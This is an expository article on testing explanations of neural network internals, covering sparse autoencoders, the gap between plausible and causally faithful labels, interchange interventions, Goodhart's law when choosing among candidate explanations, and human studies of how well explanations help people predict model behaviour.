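# Plausible explanations versus causally tested accounts of neural network internals

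## What an explanation of a network's internals claims, and three ways to judge it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers a neural network computes to learn how it arrives at its outputs. Its findings are often short explanations in words, such as "this unit responds to text about rain" or "these parts together copy a name from earlier in the sentence". A reader can check such an explanation in three ways. They can compare it with a few examples and judge whether it is convincing. They can use it to predict when the unit will be active on new text, and count how often the prediction is right. Or they can alter the unit and see whether the network's output changes as the explanation implies. An explanation that does well on one check can fail another.

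### Activations, neurons, features and circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed by training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. Activations are the numbers the network computes at an internal stage while processing an input. A large language model produces thousands of them per token at every layer, and each such list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A neuron is one entry in the list, which corresponds to one axis of the space.

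The obvious way to interpret a network is to read its neurons one at a time, which is easiest if each neuron responds to a single property. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for one visual property, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some neurons in real networks behave like this, but they seem to be rare in large language models. A typical neuron there responds to several concepts with no evident connection, which researchers call polysemanticity.

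The leading account of why this happens is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can use a different one of these nearly perpendicular directions for each concept. One active concept then looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but this interference does little harm when concepts seldom occur together.

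Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a small network trained to store five properties of differing importance in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Five different directions cannot all lie along two axes, so each neuron helps represent several properties. It is less certain how far this applies to large language models. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in those models as a hypothesis. They also cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to represent each property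 separately.

If concepts lie along directions, then directions are better units to study than neurons, and researchers call them features. The word has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and leaned towards a slightly circular one, in which a feature is a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that is predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Nobody can apply that definition before running an experiment. In everyday use, a feature is any direction or pattern in the activations that someone takes to represent one concept. This looser definition is more practical when the causal role is in doubt.

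A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. One well-known circuit continues repeated sequences, so that a network given A B C A B predicts C. It uses two attention heads, components that move information between token positions. The first head stores at each position which token came before, so the position of C records that B preceded it. At the second B, the other head uses this record to locate C, and the network predicts C as the next token.

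### The sparse autoencoder and what its loss leaves out

Finding feature directions by hand is slow, and the usual automatic tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small separate network that learns to rebuild the activations of the large one from a few entries of a big dictionary. Write h for the list of activations at some point in the large network. The SAE first computes a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then adds up dictionary directions in the proportions that z gives, which yields a reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts both steps to make the following quantity small, on average over a large body of text:

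loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the reconstructed ones. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes activity in the dictionary. Counting the active entries would be a more direct penalty, but a count provides no useful gradient for training, so the standard version adds up their absolute values. The SAE could halve this penalty without becoming any sparser by halving every entry of z and doubling the length of every dictionary direction, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Designers therefore usually fix the length of each direction at one.

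Neither term of the loss measures readability. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the loss would be just as low if nobody could make sense of the directions. Many of the directions turn out to be readable, which is an empirical discovery and the reason the method is popular. A person or a language model labels each entry afterwards by looking at the passages on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common.

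The formula also omits the network's output. The SAE receives h and returns ĥ, and none of the layers after h are included. Training therefore favors dictionary entries that account for variation in the activations, whether or not any later layer uses that variation. Explained variance, the usual measure of reconstruction quality, ignores the later layers too. It is one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. Researchers often also replace h with ĥ and measure how well the large network still performs. This tests the dictionary as a whole, but not whether the label on any single entry is correct.

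### Plausibility and faithfulness

Suppose that a researcher collects the twenty passages on which some neuron is most active. They mention drizzle, umbrellas, a monsoon, a match called off in a downpour. The researcher labels the neuron "words about rain", and anyone who sees the label next to the passages will agree with it. (The neuron is invented, but this is how people label real ones.)

So far, the label is only plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either one without the other. Suppose a system has an extra component that writes a justification for each decision, and this component was trained on justifications that people wrote. It learns to produce text that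 people find satisfying, but nothing makes that text reflect how the system decided.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry about the people who rely on such text. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be, in their words, "the worst-case scenario", since one that looked wrong would at least put the judge on guard. They conclude that human opinion about the quality of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they already understood the reasoning they would not need the explanation.

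An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. In another of their thought experiments, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misidentifies the words that mattered.

Jacovi and Goldberg thought perfect faithfulness was probably out of reach. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so for some inputs it will deviate from what the model does. They thought the field was spending too much effort on finding these counterexamples, and they wanted degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions, or faithful on one region of inputs but not on another. They left the scale for others to build. A graded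 notion is surely right for explanations as coarse as "words about rain", but without an agreed scale almost any explanation can count as partly faithful.

Later that year Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, restated faithfulness as an accurate account of the causes of a decision, and showed that even such an account can mislead. They studied a type of text classifier in which one component selects words and a second component, seeing only those words, makes the decision. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation by construction. But the first component could settle the answer itself and pass it on as a code, for instance by selecting words near the start of a text for "positive" and near the end for "negative". To test for such a code, they trained another classifier on only the positions of the selected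 words. On film reviews, for one of the methods, it recovered the decision 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. Although this does not prove that the second component used the code, it shows that a reader could be told the true causal chain and still misunderstand what the selected words were doing.

### Predicting when a part is active

We can't measure an explanation's faithfulness directly, but we can test its consequences by experiment. The simplest test of a neuron's label is to check when the neuron fires. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) call this the observational mode of evaluation. They read a label as the claim that the neuron is active on all the texts that fit the description and on no others. For a neuron labelled "years between 2000 and 2003", the claim would be false if the neuron didn't fire on "2001"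 or if it fired on "pizza".

A label's predictive accuracy is how well it does at this task. This is a stricter standard than plausibility because the test uses new texts, while the top twenty passages leave out those that activate the neuron moderately and those about rain that don't activate it at all. Most automated grading of labels is a version of this test, in which a language model predicts activations from the label alone.

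Suppose a researcher writes two hundred new sentences about rain and two hundred about other things, and the rain neuron fires on nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second. The label is then a well-supported description of when the neuron is active, but observation alone can't show whether the network uses that activity.

### Swapping an internal value

In an intervention, a researcher changes an internal value that the network computed from its input, then observes the output. The most important kind for testing explanations is the interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines it as running the system on a "base" input while fixing chosen internal variables at the values they would have had on a different "source" input. The replacements are therefore values the system produces, rather than arbitrary numbers.

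Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a program that adds three numbers. The program adds the first two to get a partial sum, then adds the third. On [1, 3, 5] the partial sum is 4 and the output is 9, and on [4, 5, 6] the partial sum is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the program on [1, 3, 5] again but replace its partial sum with the 9 from the other run, the third number is still 5, so the output must be 9 + 5 = 14, which neither input produces on its own.

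Next take a neural network that also adds three numbers correctly. Its inner workings are unknown, and someone proposes that a certain group of neurons holds the partial sum. The test is the same. Run the network on both inputs, copy the activations of that group from the [4, 5, 6] run into the [1, 3, 5] run, and let the remaining layers finish. The hypothesis predicts 14. Rival ideas about what the neurons hold predict other numbers, provided that no other part of the network carries the same information:

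| What the neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| The sum of all three numbers | 15 |
| The first number only | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |

An output of 14 is one piece of evidence for the hypothesis. A single swap is seldom enough, though. This one doesn't distinguish the two rows that give 12, but other pairs of inputs would. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the adding example with other numbers, requires the network and the program to agree for every pair of inputs. Three digits from 0 to 9 give a thousand inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a computer can try them all. A language model has too many pairs to test them all, so researchers report the share of tested swaps on which the network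 does what the hypothesis predicts. A network can handle every ordinary input correctly and still score poorly on this measure.

Even a perfect score doesn't rule out every other explanation. Neurons that held the first two numbers separately, without adding them, would also pass all million tests, because swapping both numbers has the same effect as swapping their sum.

An explanation's interventional accuracy is how well it predicts the results of such changes. Huang and colleagues apply the idea to single neurons. If a neuron represents the concept of a year, replacing its value while the model completes "The year after 2023 is" should change the year the model outputs.

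### Encoded information and used information

Geiger and colleagues also built a tiny adding network by hand to show how far observation can mislead. It has three hidden units. The first computes the partial sum of the first two inputs, the second computes the sum of all three, and the third copies the last input. The output is the sum of these values weighted by 0, 1 and 0. On [1, 3, 5], the units hold 4, 9 and 5, and the output is 9. Overwriting the 4 with a 9 does not change the output, because the first unit has a weight of 0. The partial sum is encoded in the network, meaning that an observer can recover it from the activations, but the network does not use it.

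Trained networks show a milder form of the same gap. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked the neurons of a multilingual language model by their relevance to grammatical properties such as number and gender, across nine languages. Two of their rankings came from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off the activations. The third ranked neurons by how much their average values differed between, for example, singular and plural words. This third ranking did not stand out when judged by how well a probe could recover the property. But it was better than the other two at picking out neurons that the model used, which they tested by altering the top-ranked neurons. They concluded that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but is not the same.

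The last test of the rain neuron is whether changing its value changes the network's prediction. Given "It had poured all morning, so before leaving she picked up her", the network predicts "umbrella". Given the same sentence with "The sun had shone all morning", it predicts "sunglasses". The researcher runs the rainy sentence again, but replaces the neuron's value with its value from the sunny sentence. If the network relied on this neuron for the information that it was raining, the probability of "umbrella" should fall relative to that of "sunglasses", but it doesn't change for this pair or for several hundred similar ones.

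So the label still describes well when the neuron fires, but there is no support for using it to describe what the neuron contributes. This doesn't show that the network never uses the neuron. Barez and colleagues caution that in a related test, which erases information, unchanged performance can also mean that other pathways carry the same information. Ten other neurons might respond to rain, and any few of them might be enough. The neuron could also matter for some output that these sentences don't involve. Swapping it together with the other candidates would test the first possibility, and using a wider range of prompts would test the second.

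The same split is well documented for SAE features. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared labels written from a feature's most activating inputs with labels written from its effect on the output. Each kind did better on its own type of test, often by up to 15–30%. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that amplifying a feature that tracks a concept in the input but scores low on output effect has no meaningful influence on the text the model writes. *From Input to Output* (2026) examined 215 features for which both an input description and an output description had passed testing. One feature responded to text about eligibility for a programme and promoted words such as "apply" and "file", a different but related concept. Another had one description about progress and one about the conventions of British English, with no established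 link between them.

A feature can also have a precise role in the computation without corresponding to any recognisable input or output token. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes that this can happen with features that affect which earlier positions in a text the model attends to. A person who read such a feature's top examples would find no theme and would probably dismiss it as noise.

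## Theory: why a proxy measure comes apart from what it tracks

Researchers who can't observe faithfulness directly have to grade explanations by a proxy measure, which is a quantity people measure or optimise in place of the one they want. Plausibility and predictive accuracy are examples. A proxy can agree well with the real goal across a pool of explanations and still mislead anyone who uses it to choose the best one. The best-known statement of this problem comes from economics.

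### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, many central banks began to set targets for the money supply as a way to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the episode, the economist Charles Goodhart writes that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets, though he grants that the oil shock and high inflation would have weakened the relationships anyway.

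Goodhart made this point at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published his paper the next year. He proposed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had only limited evidence for it. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the wording people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

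In both settings, people react to the target. Goodhart notes that the people being controlled change their behaviour to meet it, and that the authorities also have an incentive to show that they succeeded. A neuron does not react when somebody grades its label. But a measure can also fail when nobody reacts to it, so Goodhart's law can still apply to explanations of networks.

### Four mechanisms

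Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which this can happen. In their setup, someone has a goal G that they cannot evaluate, so they rely on a proxy M and accept only the options for which M exceeds some threshold. A Goodhart effect is a collapse, caused by this optimisation, of the statistical relationship between M and G. Here the options are candidate explanations, G is their faithfulness and M is the score that a researcher gives them. (The examples about explanations below are invented.)

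Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus noise. Selecting for a high score then also selects for high noise, so the winner's true value is predictably lower than its score. Suppose a researcher tests many labels for one neuron on the same fifty sentences. The top label is probably a decent one that those fifty sentences happened to suit. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four effects because every inexact measure has it. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this is just the expected error of an imperfect measure, whereas Goodhart's law is about things going wrong unexpectedly. The post concedes that people may underestimate the size of this error, and the arithmetic below suggests that they easily could.

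Extremal Goodhart occurs when options with extreme scores differ in kind from the ordinary ones on which people observed the relationship between the proxy and its target. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for. Similarly, suppose researchers find that a language model's grades agree well with expert opinion on three hundred explanations written by people, and then use the model to pick the best of a million machine-written explanations. The winner may be unlike any of the three hundred, in which case the earlier agreement is weak evidence that its grade is accurate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply.

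In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are only indirectly connected, and acting to raise the proxy changes or breaks the connection. For example, a teacher can raise test scores by altering them, without students learning anything. Suppose that long explanations of neurons tend to be right because a researcher who has studied a neuron for weeks has more to write about it. Asking for longer explanations will then produce the length without the weeks of study. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. If informative answers to questions are both longer and better, an automated grader may learn to favour length, and choosing answers by its grades then yields longer ones that are no better. The paper uses "causal Goodhart" more loosely than Manheim and Garrabrant, who reserve the term for cases where someone intervenes and would class mere choosing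 as regressional or extremal Goodhart.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent whose goals differ from those of the person using the measure. If a company knows that its auditors favour explanations that read well, it has a reason to submit such explanations whether or not they are faithful. Such an agent can exploit any of the other three mechanisms, for instance by steering the auditors towards cases where their measure is noisiest.

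### The best of a thousand explanations

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidate explanations. Each has a truth, which stands for its faithfulness, and an error, and the researcher sees only their sum:

score = truth + error

Truth and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A truth of 0 is average for the pool, and a truth of 2 is higher than about 98% of it. The researcher picks the candidate with the highest score.

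The largest of 1,000 draws from such a distribution lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the truest candidate has a truth of about 3.2. The score is the sum of truth and error, which are independent, so their variances add to 2 and the score's standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest score is therefore 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6, on average. Truth and error have the same distribution, so each accounts for half of that on average, and the highest-scoring candidate has an expected truth of about 2.3.

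The researcher has done better than picking a candidate at random, which would give an expected truth of 0. But about eleven candidates in the pool have a truth above 2.3, and the winning score is twice the winner's expected truth. Anyone who took the 4.6 at face value would believe they had found an explanation as good as the best one in about half a million.

A larger pool improves the winner, but it also increases the overstatement:

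| Candidates | Highest score | Truth of the highest scorer | Truth of the truest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The score also becomes less informative near the top. Its correlation with truth is 0.71 across the whole pool but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scorers, so it separates good explanations from bad ones much better than it ranks the good ones. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove a general version of this for normal variables, including cases where the error depends on the truth. If truth varies more than error, stricter selection pushes the correlation towards zero while the expected truth rises without limit, an outcome they call benign.

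If the error comes from chance in the choice of test sentences, the researcher can correct the overstatement by scoring the winner again on new sentences, where its score will average 2.3. Rescoring doesn't recover the truer candidates that lost. It also fails if the error has a lasting source, such as a grader that gives extra points for confident prose, because the grader will give those points again on the new sentences.

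### How rare large errors are

In the table above, the winner always got truer as the number of candidates grew. Whether this happens depends on how quickly large errors become rare, which is described by the tail of the error's distribution.

To score above a given threshold, a candidate with a truth of 1 needs a slightly smaller error than a candidate with a truth of 0. The next table shows how many times more likely the truer candidate is to score above the threshold, for three error distributions. The normal error is the one used above, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the probability that the power-law error exceeds x is proportional to x^−2.5.

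| Height of the bar | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | over 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 1.03 |

With normal errors, a truer candidate's advantage in clearing the bar grows as the bar rises. With exponential errors the advantage is constant, so if truth has an upper limit, raising the bar eventually stops changing the mix of candidates that clear it. With power-law errors the advantage disappears, because an error of 100 is hardly rarer than an error of 99. The candidates that clear a very high bar are then about as true as the pool they came from. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains the difference by the most likely way to reach a high total, which is a moderate amount of both truth and error for light-tailed quantities such as normal ones, and an enormous amount of one or the other for heavy-tailed ones.

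El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out these cases for errors that are independent of the truth. When the truth and the error are both normally distributed, the expected truth keeps rising as selection gets stricter. When the truth is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected truth rises and then levels off. When the error follows a power law instead, the expected truth rises, then falls sharply to the pool's average.

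They also offer a rough rule for how narrowly to select when errors are heavy-tailed in this way. Even if score and truth have a correlation of 0.9 across the pool, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995, which few measures reach.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more general results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which don't rely on one particular formula for the distributions but still assume independence. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and truth has a finite average but no upper limit, then the expected truth grows without limit as the score required for selection rises. If the error is subexponential, which roughly means that a large sum of two errors is almost always due to one huge error, and the tail of truth is sufficiently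 lighter, then the expected truth returns to the pool average. They call this second outcome catastrophic, although a reader of the earlier post objected that ending up where one started is hardly a catastrophe. For explanations it is worse than that, because an average explanation with a record score will attract trust that it would not attract otherwise.

### Errors that depend on the truth

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the error seems not to be independent of the true value in practice. When the two are dependent, selecting by the proxy can give a worse result than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but its extremes are larger for worse candidates. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value falls without limit. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, where large errors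 occur with low true values, the expected true value falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the error has lighter tails, so heavier tails are not always worse.

Even when error is light-tailed, harder selection may not keep increasing the true value if the error and the true value are not independent. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives a counterexample in its discussion. It starts with normally distributed true values with a standard deviation of 1 and independent normal error with a variance of 4, so harder selection keeps raising the expected true value. If the error is then removed from every candidate whose true value lies outside the range from −1 to 1, the measure becomes more accurate, but the expected true value under hard selection stays below 1. The best candidates no longer have the large positive errors that helped them pass the threshold, so mediocre candidates with large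 errors are selected instead.

Something similar could easily happen with explanations. A grader has little room to interpret a precise label such as "years between 2000 and 2003", but may read a vague one such as "words to do with change" either harshly or very generously. A researcher who keeps only the highest scores will keep the generous readings. The top-scoring label could then be so broad that it would suit many other features equally well.

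El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple algorithm that recommends content to a user, with a formula that estimates the user's satisfaction. The measure and the goal use the same formula, except that the measure underestimates how addictive the content is. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version that does best on the measure scores 61,099 on it and only 986 on the goal, while another version scores 56,539 on the goal. This is a toy model, but a correlation of 0.8 would reassure most people validating a new measure.

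Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw this work together in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They read this work as showing that the effect of optimising a proxy depends mainly on how heavy the tail of the error is relative to the tail of the true value. Optimisation remains useful when the true value has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier. They note that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions. They also argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems, because the gap between proxy and goal can grow along every dimension that the proxy leaves out. This last argument is a judgement about the world that no theorem here establishes.

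The few available measurements are indirect, but they suggest otherwise. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks that score AI-written text as a stand-in for human preferences. The scores looked light-tailed in most of the tests and ambiguous in one. The tests measured whole scores rather than the error in them, so the tail of the error can only be guessed. Reward models also don't score explanations of neurons.

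Many explanation scores are bounded, for example between 0 and 1, so their errors can't follow a power law in the strict sense. But false explanations can still get the maximum score. When true and false candidates both score 1, choosing by score amounts to choosing among them at random.

### Choosing is already optimisation

In the calculation and in all the results about rising score thresholds, optimisation means only keeping the candidates with high scores, and no training is involved. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, selection alone is likewise enough to produce the regressional and extremal effects. Any researcher who produces several explanations and keeps the best-looking one is therefore optimising, even if they don't think of it that way.

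Researchers can easily underestimate the number of candidates. A researcher who drafts ten labels for each of a hundred features, and presents the feature with the highest-scoring label, has picked one label out of a thousand. If the model above applied, that label would score 4.6, but its true quality would be 2.3. Someone who looks through a thousand features for a clear example to put in a figure is also picking one out of a thousand. The example may be accurate, but readers who take it as typical will overestimate how clear the other features are.

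Researchers also select among methods. They might try several settings of a sparse autoencoder, or several ways of arranging its features on a page, and keep the one that gives the neatest picture, which makes neatness the proxy. This can happen without any one person searching. If five groups each try a different method and only the group with the tidiest result writes it up, the published picture is still the neatest of five.

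Training an explainer to raise a score, for instance by rewarding text from which another network can rebuild the activations, applies the same pressure to a far larger set of possible explanations. Whether training behaves just like selection is disputed. In the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a critic objected that the two are generally not the same and that their equivalence should not be the favoured hypothesis. A co-author of the post replied that equivalence is a sensible default, because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found over-optimisation at the same relative rate under both. The co-author added that training might still favour truth over error, but someone would have to engineer it to do so.

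The mathematics also doesn't determine how large the gap is for any real measure of explanations. The figure of 2.3 assumes that error varies exactly as much as truth. If the error's standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 1, the best-scoring of 1,000 candidates would have an expected truth of about 3.2, almost as good as the truest one. If it were 3, the best-scoring candidate would have a score above 10 and an expected truth of about 1. A researcher can't tell from the scores alone how much of their spread is error, and would need explanations whose truth is known by other means to find out.

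## Studies of human judgement: what convinces people and what helps them predict

Researchers commonly measure how plausible an explanation is in three ways. They ask people to rate it, have a language model rate it, or compare the words it highlights with the words people marked as the reason for an answer. The comparison uses overlap scores such as those listed in *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025). If a person marks four words, the explanation highlights five, and three words are in both sets, the precision is 3/5, the recall is 3/4, and the intersection over union is 3/6.

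None of these methods examines the network itself. Human marks record why a person would give the answer, so two networks that reach it in different ways get the same score if their explanations highlight the same words. Language-model judges have the same limitation. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade explanations on six statements, including "This explanation of how the AI model works is accurate." GPT-4o was given the question, the answer, the explanation and some reference explanations, but nothing about the model's internals, so its grade could only reflect whether the explanation sounded accurate.

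### Attractive pictures and testable claims

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition. Many methods at the time produced pictures, such as a heatmap highlighting the ears in a photograph of a cat. A striking picture can make people feel that they understand a network, whether or not the picture is accurate. Researchers who choose examples by eye may also pick ones that suit their story, even unintentionally. Leavitt and Morcos thought that researchers too often assumed, without checking, that the method reflects something real about the network and that the example is typical.

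In an example they borrow from another researcher, a neuron responds to images of random static. A method that computes the neuron's single best input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron most.

Their main remedy was to make falsifiable claims, which they illustrated by improving one claim in steps. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is untestable, because nobody can say what would count against it. The claim that such neurons exist is testable but weak, since some might exist by chance. A better claim is that removing them lowers the network's accuracy. The strongest version is that removing neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions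 spread across many neurons, and a way to compare the two.

Morcos and Leavitt also wanted researchers to test whether explanations help the people they are meant for. They cite two studies of saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an input that supposedly mattered. The maps did not improve people's predictions of a network's behaviour in one study and improved them only weakly in the other. This may be because the maps look meaningful but have little to do with the network. Some methods produce almost the same map for a network with random weights. Morcos and Leavitt chose two families of methods that already had known problems, so their paper doesn't show how common such problems are.

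### The 2021 experiment on feature visualisation

In a prediction test, the right answer is whatever the network does. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of test. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts what happens when the input changes.

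Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, applied the counterfactual idea to single units of an image classifier. They tested feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a unit's activation. Its supporters believed that these synthetic images isolate what causes the unit to respond. Photographs seemed less informative because, for example, dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, and a viewer can't tell which matters.

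For each unit, the researchers took a photograph that activated it strongly and made two copies, each with a square patch covered. They placed one patch where covering the image reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Four groups also saw nine reference images for the unit: synthetic images, strongly activating photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. A fifth group saw no reference images. Each group had 50 online participants, and the two lead authors took the test in all five conditions as experts.

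| Reference images | Online participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Mixture | 67% | 68% |
| Blurred photographs | 66% | 70% |

(The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic images.) Among the online participants, only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. If people either know the answer or guess, 60% accuracy corresponds to knowing it in one trial out of five, and 67% to knowing it in about one out of three. The images therefore supplied the answer in roughly one trial out of seven, and synthetic images did this no better than photographs.

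Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. The researchers excluded anyone who failed any of five checks, which included easy catch trials and a minimum time, and the experts did only slightly better than the participants. Simple rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well as people with reference images. Choosing the copy that left the main object visible scored 63%, as did choosing the copy whose covered region had less contrast.

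The experiment used only one network and one way of altering images, and a square patch of fixed size can't cover a feature precisely. Accuracy also varied a lot between units. But the experiment directly tested the claim that these pictures show people what causes a unit to respond, and the pictures had no advantage over ordinary photographs.

### Later studies with people

Newer visualisations may work better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study that tested a newer method, MACO, with 174 participants and three networks, closely following the 2021 design. Which type of visualisation people saw, if any, significantly predicted whether they chose correctly, but statistical significance doesn't measure how much the images helped.

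In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in a related test, where people see a unit's most and least activating images and then choose which of two new images activates it more. The researchers replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about it. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently because people could use the least activating images to rule out the wrong answer. Earlier work had scored the first network at 83% and the second at 80%, but the second scores higher when measured from these new baselines. The flaw doesn't affect the 2021 patch experiment, which showed no least activating images and included a group that saw no reference images.

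Colin and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features from six image models, using responses from 377 people. Some participants clicked where they thought a feature would be active in a new image, while others described the feature and rated their confidence. People were most confident describing features from a model called DINOv2, but their descriptions of these features agreed least, and the other group was least accurate at locating them. Confidence ratings ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68 out of 5 across the models, so it is safer to conclude that confidence barely distinguished models that differed a good deal on the other measures.

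*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied how correct the explanations were. Its 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify wavy curves. The AI's decision depended on whether a short stretch of the curve contained an added peak or an added valley. A heatmap showed participants where to look, and it overlapped with the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice trials with feedback, the groups predicted 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the decisions correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

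People's sense of understanding fell much less. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, which performed close to chance, 40% and 37% still agreed. Averaged over the groups, no rating's correlation with accuracy was above 0.24. The correlation came mainly from the group with fully correct heatmaps, so the ratings were least informative when the explanations were wrong. The study had no group without a heatmap, so it's unclear whether poor heatmaps misled people or just failed to help.

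Prediction is an imperfect test of understanding too. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test decisions, but only 12 of them could state the rule.

Explanations in words can make people more confident in their predictions without making them much more accurate. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer a related question. Seeing GPT-4's explanation raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that may be due to chance. Participants always saw the explanations in the second phase, so seeing the questions again could account for some of the extra confidence.

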